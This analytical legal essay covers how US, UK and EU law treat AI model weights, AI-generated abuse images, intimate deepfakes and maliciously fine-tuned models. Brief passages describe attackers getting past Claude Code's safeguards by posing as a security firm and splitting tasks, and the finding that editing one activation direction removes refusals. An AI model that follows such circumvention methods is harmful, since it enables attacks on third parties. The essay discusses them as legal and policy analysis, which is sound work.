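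If interpretability researchers worked out what a model's internal numbers do, that would show only that people can learn from weights, not that they can read them as speech. People also learn from a padlock by taking it apart, as Kerr points out in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, and selling a padlock isn't speech. Bernstein chose each line of Snuffle to show other cryptographers an idea, whereas Larch's engineers did not choose the individual weights to tell anyone anything. A researcher who set the weights of a tiny model by hand, to demonstrate how such a model could add two numbers, would have a much better claim that those weights were speech.

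Developers have a stronger claim to speech protection when they publish weights for others to study, because Krause's factors include the purpose and the recipient. But publishing weights still resembles handing over a specimen. Fouchier's paper on bird flu was speech, but a vial of the altered virus would not have been, even if another virologist could have learned a lot from it. The comparison is imperfect because weights are information rather than an organism. Still, any developer can describe a release as research, and a judge would probably want to know what most of the downloaders did with the file.

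### Licences to release, and secret research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, divide a model in the opposite way from Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably protects the training and running algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights. Part of their support is weak, because they write that the judges in *Bernstein* declined to protect object code, when Fletcher had expressly left the question open. They advise lawmakers to plan for a high level of protection in case the courts disagree with them.

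Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examine two policies. One would require developers to get a licence before training a model, releasing its weights or offering it as a hosted service. If the First Amendment applies, this requirement is a prior restraint, but courts allow administrative restraints of this kind when they come with procedural safeguards. The encryption rules lacked those safeguards.

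If a court found that the licence depended on the content of a model's answers, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think it could, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, although there was no proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more convincing than the risk of losing control of an AI system. But the ban in *Holder* covered only people working with particular terrorist groups. Larch publishes to everyone, so the precedent may help the government less than they suggest.

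The other policy is to classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act classifies bomb designs. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint. Under the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could stop a publication only by showing that it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Judge Warren thought an article on the hydrogen bomb met that test, but the bomb's destructive power was already well known. In 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable evidence about AI.

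If they are right, the government can restrict the weights much more easily than the ideas used to make them. That would help a government worried about people like Dana and Colin more than one worried about rival laboratories.

### Article 10 in Europe

European judges would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and all EU members, protects the freedom to receive and impart "information and ideas". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this freedom broadly. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), it applied Article 10 to receiving television by satellite dish, reasoning that restricting the means of communication also restricts the communication. Governments may restrict the freedom by law where necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as national security, preventing crime or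 protecting other people's rights.

Once an activity counts as protected expression, most of the argument concerns whether the restriction is proportionate. In 2013, two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about their Swedish convictions. The court accepted that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights covered running the site, but it rejected the complaint because Sweden had good reason to protect copyright and the material deserved less protection than political speech. A court might similarly uphold a ban on releasing dangerous weights, though the government would have to produce evidence of the danger.

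Article 10 doesn't forbid prior restraints, but the court examines them with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it considered British orders that stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*. The court accepted the orders up to July 1987, when the book went on sale in the United States, and found a violation after that because the information was no longer secret. A government would have similar trouble defending an order against publishing weights once copies were circulating abroad.

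## Rules for harmful outputs

Most countries punish people merely for keeping photographs of child sexual abuse, even though a photograph is much more obviously a form of expression than a file of model weights. American courts have reconciled such bans with free speech by citing the harm to the child in the picture. That reasoning is hard to apply to images of children who don't exist.

### Real and invented children in American law

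In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. Obscenity is, roughly, sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment doesn't protect it, so states may ban its sale. Georgia said it was protecting the man's mind from the films, but the Court thought the state had no right to control what he watched alone in his own house.

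In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), however, the Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect sexual images of real children, even if they aren't obscene. It reasoned that making the images requires abusing a child, selling them gives people a reason to make more, and each copy in circulation adds to the child's injury. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession, in a case about four photographs a man kept at home. The Court said Ohio was trying to destroy the market for these images and could reasonably expect that punishing possession would reduce demand for new ones. The possession ban therefore rests on the harm done by making and circulating the images.

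In 1996 Congress also banned computer-made sexual pictures that only appear to show a child. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because such pictures record no crime and their production injures nobody. The government argued that abusers might use the pictures to seduce children, and that the pictures might encourage viewers to commit abuse. The Court answered that a remote chance of later crime doesn't justify suppressing speech. It also doubted that virtual pictures sustain the trade in real ones, reasoning that if the two were interchangeable, few people would risk prison by abusing a real child to make pictures.

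Congress tried again in 2003 with a narrower law against producing, distributing, receiving or possessing obscene pictures of child abuse, whether or not the child exists. Limiting the law to obscenity avoids one constitutional problem, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, but *Stanley* protects people who keep it at home.

### United States v. Anderegg

The government alleges that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and generated hundreds of realistic sexual pictures of young children. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent such pictures to a child, and police linked the account to Anderegg. Prosecutors, who concede that the pictures show no real child, charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene pictures, and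 with transferring them to a minor.

A trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin agreed, in *United States v. Anderegg* (Seventh Circuit, 2026). The full opinion, reprinted in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), addresses the government's arguments that *Stanley* did not apply. Prosecutors pointed out that the laptop had crossed state lines, but the judges replied that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. Prosecutors also suggested that *Stanley* covers only obscenity involving adults, but its reasoning depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

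The government's other arguments had already failed at the Supreme Court in 2002. The Court had left room for stronger evidence linking virtual pictures to real abuse, but the government brought none this time. The appeals judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. For example, many people caught with real abuse images have also behaved in other worrying ways, but this doesn't show that the pictures caused the behaviour.

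The argument about proof has probably strengthened the most since 2002. If nobody can tell a generated picture from a photograph, a defendant can claim that the real child in a photograph is invented, and police can waste months looking for a child who doesn't exist. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They recalled that Justice Thomas had foreseen this difficulty in 2002 and thought it might one day justify a narrow ban.

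The ruling protects only possession at home. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the pictures were not part of the appeal, and they remain. A home computer saves a picture almost as soon as it produces it, so a prosecutor who can't charge someone with possessing the picture may still be able to charge them with producing it. People who download such pictures are also exposed to prosecution. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a different federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures of children, and considered it irrelevant that the children were fictional. The two decisions are compatible because one concerns receipt and the other possession at home, but few computer users would recognise that distinction.

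By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had asked for a rehearing or gone to the Supreme Court. The ordinary deadline for a petition was 23 November, though a justice can extend it by up to sixty days. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, called on the Court to clarify the law. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a statement by the child-protection group PACT, objects that image models learn from existing pictures, so their output still draws on real children. The objection has some basis, since in 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than a thousand abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. But it supports a rule on training data better than a rule on what a user keeps, because punishing Anderegg would not remove those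 children's pictures from the dataset.

### The British rule on abuse images

In Britain the possession charge would almost certainly have stood. English law has banned making or distributing indecent photographs of children since 1978, and possessing them since 1988. In 1994 Parliament extended both bans to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. Possessing some drawings and cartoons has been a separate offence since 2010. The European Convention on Human Rights allows proportionate limits on the rights to private life and expression, and British judges have never recognised a right like the one in *Stanley*.

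English judges have also held that somebody who knowingly downloads an abuse image "makes" it, because the download creates a new copy on his computer. This makes the distinction between creation and possession less clear, although the maximum sentence is ten years in prison for making an image and five for possessing one.

A rule this broad is simple for police to enforce, because they need not establish whether a child is real. However, a developer who tests whether a model will produce abuse images commits a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers run such checks. Any country that punishes creation regardless of purpose will need a similar exemption.

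### Sharing intimate pictures of adults

In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court left in place a separate ban on altering an innocent photograph of a real child to make it sexual, because such a picture affects the child's interests even though the scene never happened. Laws on intimate deepfakes apply the same reasoning to adults like Ruth.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly use an online service to publish a fake intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm. The picture must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to mistake it for a real one, and must not concern a matter of public interest. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act also criminalizes threatening to publish such a picture, but not making or keeping one, so Colin doesn't violate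 it during his week of private use. He probably does when he sends the picture to the office chat, although the Act doesn't define "publish" and a court would have to decide whether sending it to a small group counts.

The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene pictures of child abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). A judge sentenced him to 15 years, 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. Most of that sentence must rest on the other crimes, since the Act's own maximum is so low. In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two more people with posting thousands of fake images and videos of celebrities, elected officials and acquaintances, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern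 District of New York's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. All three cases began with pictures that other people could see.

The Act also requires platforms to remove a picture when a victim sends a signed request that identifies it and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that nobody yet knows what efforts are reasonable. A cropped copy is arguably no longer identical, so Ruth might have to file again for each version. The duty applies to services open to the public but not to email, and probably not to an office chat.

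The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and opened a website for complaints. On 20 May it sent warnings to about a dozen unnamed services. In a template for these warnings, the FTC (2026) mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and services that gave victims no way to request removal.

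That figure strengthens gatekeepers' usual incentive to block too much. If a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that leaving a picture up breaks the rule, the expected penalty is as much as $1,060. Removing it carries no penalty, because the Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The Act also gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act a weapon of mass censorship. That seems too strong for a duty that starts with a complaint about a specific picture. Still, a politician could complain about an embarrassing but genuine news photograph, and the platform would have little reason to resist. Requiring an appeal process and penalising knowingly false requests would solve much of this problem without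 delaying honest requests.

### Creating them, or asking for them

Since 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Sharing such an image, or threatening to, was already a crime under British law. The Act also makes it a separate offence to request one, even if nobody makes the image or the person asked is abroad. The usual maximum sentence is six months in prison. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, and ministers must review within two years how that defence works.

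Colin would therefore be guilty as soon as his model finished the picture. Supporters of this rule think that making pornography of Ruth wrongs her even if she never finds out. Others think the law should apply only once someone is injured, and that a picture nobody else sees is close to a private fantasy. But a picture, unlike a fantasy, can leak. If a colleague borrows Colin's laptop or a thief copies the disk, the picture can hurt Ruth even though Colin never meant to send it. A modest penalty for creating it seems fair given that risk, and the offence interferes with almost no useful activity.

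The requesting offence fits someone who pays a stranger on a forum to make the picture. It fits a chatbot user less well, because under the Act a request must be made to a person or made available to people. A prompt typed privately into a program is neither, so prosecutors would have to show that the user created something. English law also doesn't generally punish attempts at offences this minor. So if the model refuses a private prompt, the user has probably committed no crime under these sections, although DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the harm as starting at the request. The same article calls enforcement against anonymous users the real test.

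Parliament then added more duties in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that platforms must remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, and executives can face personal liability if they ignore an order from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Courts can order an offender to delete the image, and ministers can set up a register of digital fingerprints so that internet companies can recognise copies. The Act also creates an offence aimed at suppliers of "nudifying" tools.

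### What Grok's provider could stop

Britain enacted its creation offence in the summer of 2025 but did not bring it into force until later. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes that step to the dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests that Grok undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days, of which roughly 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate included pictures of people in swimwear, so many of the pictures would not be illegal even in Britain.

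On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok image requests on its network to paying subscribers. This probably deterred some people, since a payment reveals who they are, but subscribers could still use the capability. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. Reuters journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get sexualised pictures of real people, even after telling it that the people had not consented.

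Within about two weeks of the outcry, the provider could change what every user received. No prosecutor could have dealt with three million pictures in that time. The American 48-hour removal duty did not yet apply, and it would have begun only after each woman had found her picture and complained. But refusing at generation is imperfect at this scale, since a filter that stopped 99% of three million pictures would still let 30,000 through. Users can also go elsewhere. Strahler had used more than a hundred models, and Colin runs his own copy at home.

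It is also unclear who made the Grok pictures. The user chose the woman and asked for the change, while xAI supplied the model, decided what it would refuse and posted the result from its own account. The British offence applies only to someone who intentionally creates an image of a particular person, a description that fits the user much better than xAI. A duty to take reasonable precautions suits the company's role better, because a regulator can then examine its filters as a whole without proving what anyone there knew about one picture.

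### Comparing the acts

| Act | Who can see it | Intrusion needed to enforce a rule | Distance from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating at home | Only the user | Searching a private computer | Further choices usually come first, though a real person may be wronged already |
| Generating on a hosted model | The user and the provider | The provider inspects requests and results | The same, but the provider can still prevent it |
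| Keeping | Only the holder, unless he uses online storage | Searching a computer or account | Usually remote, except for pictures that record real abuse |
| Sharing | Recipients, and often a platform | Little for public posts, much for encrypted messages | Immediate |
| Threatening to share | The victim | None, because she can hand over the message | Immediate |

For pictures of real people, sharing them or threatening to share them deserves the heaviest penalties and most of the police's attention. Creating them should be a lesser offence, mainly for cases where somebody finds the picture by other means, and it would be a poor reason to search homes. Where creation is already a crime, a possession offence adds little except against people who collect pictures others made. A ban on possessing real child abuse images is better justified, since the harm to the child continues for as long as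 copies circulate.

### Advice on weapons and hacking

Text usually causes harm later, when somebody acts on it. A criminal, a novelist and a hospital's security officer could all ask a model how attackers get into hospital networks and receive the same answer. A ban on generating or keeping that answer would apply to all three. The case for punishing users therefore depends on what they intend, which the offences of attempt, conspiracy and preparing an attack already cover. The conversation with the model can be evidence of the plan.

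Such offences are harder to apply to providers. Section 842(p), the American ban on teaching people to make bombs, requires a criminal purpose or knowledge of a particular person's plan, and a company answering millions of strangers normally has neither. Civil liability requires less. A plaintiff might show that the company failed to take reasonable care, though she would also have to show that the answer made a difference. A soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information and warnings. If so, a refusal might only have delayed him by an hour while he used a search engine.

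Section 230 broadly protects American websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It covers information provided by someone else, which may not include a model's answers. Justice Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that text written by AI might not be protected. If he is right, an AI provider is more exposed to lawsuits than a forum whose members post the same harmful instructions. That seems reasonable, because the provider can train its model to refuse, while a forum has no comparable control over what its members write.

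A duty to refuse works best for a short list of subjects where even one good answer could do great damage, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. It works badly for hacking, where each step can look innocent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. The attackers claimed to work for a security firm and divided the operation into small, ordinary-looking tasks. Anthropic noticed a pattern across many requests, which a filter checking one answer at a time would probably have missed. It then closed the accounts and told the victims.

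Monitoring of that kind is effective because it covers everyone, but it also intrudes on the privacy of people who tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. In the United States, a legal duty to monitor could also help criminals. Companies must report abuse images that they find, as Meta did in Anderegg's case, but federal law does not require them to search. If the government forces a company to search, a court may treat the company as acting for the police, and searching without a warrant can make the evidence unusable. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) warns that an FTC settlement with a platform accused of doing little to block abuse images creates this danger.

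A duty to report suspicious users would mostly flag harmless people, even with accurate software, because so few users plan attacks. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its software flags 99% of the planners and only 0.1% of everybody else. It would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so roughly one report in a thousand would be right. People would have to review the cases before anyone called the police, and they would miss some planners and report some harmless users. OpenAI had banned the account of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Its staff had considered telling the police months before the attack but decided that the messages didn't show an imminent threat. Under a duty limited to specific and credible threats, they would have had to make the same judgment. A legal penalty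 for not reporting might have led them to call the police, but it would also lead companies to report many harmless users.

### Whether the answers are speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested a provider's liability for harm to the user. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a character from a television series. She sued the chatbot's maker and Google, arguing that the product was defective and the companies negligent. The companies answered that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot wrote.

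In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

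Other courts have applied free-speech rules to AI-made material without deciding whether a company speaks when its model answers a user. Two days before the *Garcia* decision, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer that he had embezzled money. It applied ordinary defamation law, including the First Amendment's protections for publishers. In August 2025 a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes, but that case was brought by a man who had himself chosen to post the material, a parody of Kamala Harris with an artificial voice. The judges in *Anderegg* applied *Stanley* to a model's pictures, but *Stanley* concerns what a person may view at home.

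Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally covers such answers, because companies shape their models' output and users have a right to receive information and to use a model in composing their own speech. Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody at the company means to communicate the particular answer, or even knows what it will be. Salib seems right about the company, at least for most answers. But the users' interest remains, and if the First Amendment didn't protect it, a state could ban AI answers that criticise its governor.

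Even full protection wouldn't rule out every lawsuit, as the case against the publisher of *Hit Man* showed. Protection would matter more for careless answers than for deliberate help. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopedia, because publishers could not be expected to check every fact. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot's advice can resemble the encyclopedia when a user is reading about mushrooms, or the charts when a user photographs a mushroom and asks if it is safe to eat.

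Lawmakers can avoid some of this uncertainty by regulating how a provider runs its service. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. It also lets injured people sue. A company could still object that part of this duty depends on content. A requirement to remind children that they are talking to a machine, or to offer them a break every three hours, would be harder to challenge.

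## Rules for models modified to cause harm

California can tell a chatbot company how to run its service because the company still runs it, but Dana's fine-tune has no provider, only people who have downloaded it. A law that applies before Colin makes a picture has to cover the file itself, and lawmakers have to decide whether to ban making, keeping or sharing it. Britain has passed an unusually complete law of this kind for models that produce child abuse images.

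### Section 72, clause by clause

Making an abuse image with AI was already a crime in Britain, but building and selling a model for that purpose was not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were training ordinary image models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models to each other at a large profit.

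Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence covers model weights and a website that runs a model for paying customers. It also covers the small add-on files that many hobbyists share in place of whole models, because these help to create images even though they do nothing alone. The images can be realistic pictures or certain drawings and cartoons. Northern Ireland's version is almost the same, while Scotland's leaves out the drawings.

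The central test is whether somebody "made or adapted" the thing "for use" in creating such images. A model's ability to produce them is not enough. Larch trained its model for general purposes, so Larch should not be guilty even if a determined user can get an abuse image out of the model. The factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets "optimised" models. But the section has no exemption for developers and does not use the word "optimised", so whether developers are protected depends on how judges read "for use".

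Courts could ask what the maker intended or what the model is evidently designed to do. The two tests will often give the same answer, because the model's name, sample pictures and training images will all indicate the same purpose. Dana's case is harder because she trained her model to stop refusing, so it may now produce abuse images along with everything else, though she may never have thought about children. A prosecutor could argue that removing a safeguard against abuse images adapts the model for making them. Dana could answer that she had no such use in mind. Her argument seems better, because otherwise almost every model without safeguards would be illegal to own, which the government has not suggested. Germany's constitutional court read similar words in the hacking-tool offence narrowly, requiring a criminal aim that is outwardly visible. English judges need not follow it, but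 they may find the reasoning attractive when the sentence can be five years.

The holder's purpose does not matter, so a collector who knows what the file is and never runs it is as guilty as someone who uses it every day. Husak objects to possession offences because the holder is still several choices away from any harm. That objection applies here too, but it is weaker than usual, because the holder of a model built only for making abuse images has no innocent choice except to delete it or hand it over. If the maker trained the model on pictures of a real victim, it also exists because of that victim's abuse.

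Every act in the section carries a maximum sentence of five years, and an offender sentenced to at least twelve months also goes on the sex offenders' register. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence are also guilty. British nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad, but it may not be possible to prosecute a foreigner who posts such a model from another country. The five-year maximum looks odd because making a single abuse image carries up to ten years, while a model can produce thousands. The difference may not matter much in practice, because someone who builds such a model will nearly always test it, and each test image is a separate crime.

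Section 72 was not in force when the Act passed. Under the commencement section, ministers choose its start date by regulation, and the official text still marked it as prospective in late August 2026. Powell's November summary, *MOJ circular*, describes a Ministry of Justice circular on newly started offences that does not include section 72. The circular covers only a few offences, so the omission is weak evidence that section 72 had not started, but there was no public sign of a start date by early December.

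### Who has a defence

A person charged with possessing the model has a defence if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing or supplying it has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The defendant has to prove these defences. The maker cannot plead ignorance, but the prosecution has to show that they made the model for the forbidden use.

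The Act also protects people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, as well as the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. It has no general defence of legitimate reason, although the Scottish offence of possessing a guide to abuse has one. An analyst who downloads a model to identify the children in its training data is probably preventing or investigating crime. A journalist, or a sociologist who downloads fifty models to measure the market, is in a weaker position.

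Under a separate exemption, a site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removed it on finding out. The Act does not define "promptly". The site loses protection only if it knows what the file is, while an individual supplier can lose the ignorance defence merely by having cause to suspect. So a site hosting a file with a suggestive name may be safe until someone reports it, even though the collector who posted it may not be. This rule weakens the site's incentive to delete everything doubtful, but it also gives the site little reason to check the files it hosts.

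### Why people may keep a nudification tool

Section 99 of the Act deals with "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. The offence covers making, adapting, supplying and offering such tools, but not possessing them, and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, and in October police received Home Office guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

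The most likely reason is that an adult, unlike a child, can consent to a fake nude picture. A nudification tool can therefore have lawful users, while a tool for making child abuse images cannot, so a possession offence for nudification tools would need proof of what each holder meant to do. The offence of creating such a picture without consent already covers Colin's use of the model, so the gap matters only when police find a nudifying model and no pictures.

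Under Section 99, whether someone made or supplied a tool for generating fake intimate images also depends on what a reasonable person would think, considering all the circumstances. This makes it harder for a seller to avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. If Dana posted her fine-tune with fake nudes of celebrities as samples, a jury would easily conclude that she supplied it for that use.

A supplier can escape conviction by proving that he took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the subject's consent. A hosted service could check identities, refuse uploaded photographs of strangers and close accounts. Dana can do none of this once people have downloaded her file, so the defence is easier to prove for hosted tools than for published ones. It would also give a company like xAI a reason to improve its filters if a court ever decides that an image-editing feature in a general chatbot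 falls within the section.

With adults, the toolmaker faces up to three years in prison, and the person who makes a picture usually faces at most six months. A heavier penalty for the toolmaker seems right because one toolmaker can serve thousands of users. The same reasoning would support a higher maximum sentence in section 72.

### Permission to test

The ban on making abuse images also applies to anyone who tests a model's safeguards against them. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025) that companies were either barred from such tests or faced serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), added that without testing, the authorities could remove images only after someone had made and shared them.

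An earlier version of the bill let ministers authorise tests for abuse images. The final version also covers tests for advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. Section 111 lets ministers set conditions, charge fees, withdraw permission and create a defence for people they have authorised. An authorised person could test whether an ordinary model can produce the material, or investigate whether somebody built a suspicious model for that purpose. The government named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, as likely testers.

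The section has been in force since June, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence, and nobody can use it until they make the regulations. The defence can cover the section 72 offence and the offence of creating an intimate picture of an adult, but not the nudification-tool offence. That omission is harmless for most tests, because a tester can lawfully possess such a tool. It could matter to a laboratory that fine-tunes its own model to see how easily Dana could remove the safeguards, since this might count as making a nudification tool. However, a court might find that a reasonable person would see only a safety test. Ministers could also add the offence to the list by regulation.

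These tests are the most useful for an open-weight model, because testing the original reveals little about the versions that will circulate. The Act removes a legal obstacle for developers who want to test, but it doesn't require them to test anything, and the companies least concerned about abuse images are the least likely to apply for authorisation. Like the credentials in Britain's proposed defence for security researchers, authorisation also suits companies and charities better than doctoral students.

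### The European ban

The European Union covered similar tools through product regulation. Its AI Act already banned a few AI practices, such as manipulating people into harming themselves. In May 2026, after the dispute over Grok, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to also ban AI systems that create child abuse images or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers supplying a system for that purpose, supplying one without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and using one to make them. Violations carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

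| | UK section 72 (child abuse images) | UK section 99 (intimate images) | EU ban (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Yes | Yes | Only as part of supplying or using a system |
| Possessing | Yes | No | No |
| Supplying | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the course of business |
| Test | Made or adapted for use in creating the images | What a reasonable person would think it is for | Its purpose, or a lack of reasonable safety measures |
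| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison | Three years in prison | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Start | No date set by late August 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European rule is better suited to xAI than to Dana. The AI Act applies to systems that people supply in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and it exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover Colin, or Dana if she posts models only as a hobby. Somebody who publishes a file of weights on a download site could also argue that the ban does not apply, because the file may be only a model, and under the Act a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

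For people like Dana, Europe relies on criminal law, which is mostly national. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to criminalise the use of AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse, as part of a revised directive that it then had to negotiate with governments. The word "primarily" also appears in the Budapest Convention's article on hacking tools. IWF (2026) urged the EU to act after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

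### Why a harmful fine-tune falls below the one-third line

Under the AI Act, somebody who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

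A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Take a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of it is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose Dana fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels. She uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is one 500,000th of the amount that would make her a provider.

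The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. To cross the threshold, Dana would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used, which is more than anyone needs to teach a model to stop refusing.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. Suppose Dana makes an add-on for an image model in fifteen minutes on a home graphics card that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. She uses 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. To reach the threshold, she would have to run the card at full speed for more than five years.

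Some modifications need no further training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each of 13 open-weight models, they found one pattern of activity that largely controlled refusal, and editing the weights to suppress it made the models comply with harmful requests. Such an edit involves essentially no training computation by the Commission's measure.

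The guideline is still a reasonable way to identify the few modifiers who have changed a model enough that they should write new documentation for it. But it cannot identify harmful fine-tunes, because the amount of computing used has almost nothing to do with the harm. Lowering the threshold 500,000-fold would cover Dana, but also nearly everybody who adapts a model for harmless tasks such as drafting letters in Welsh. The 25% threshold once proposed for California's SB 1047 had the same weakness.

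### What people find on the hosting sites

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute analysed the public descriptions and download counts of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site that specialises in image models. They identified almost 35,000 variants built to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the variants, 96% depicted women, from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone with a good home computer could make one from as few as 20 pictures in as little as 15 minutes.

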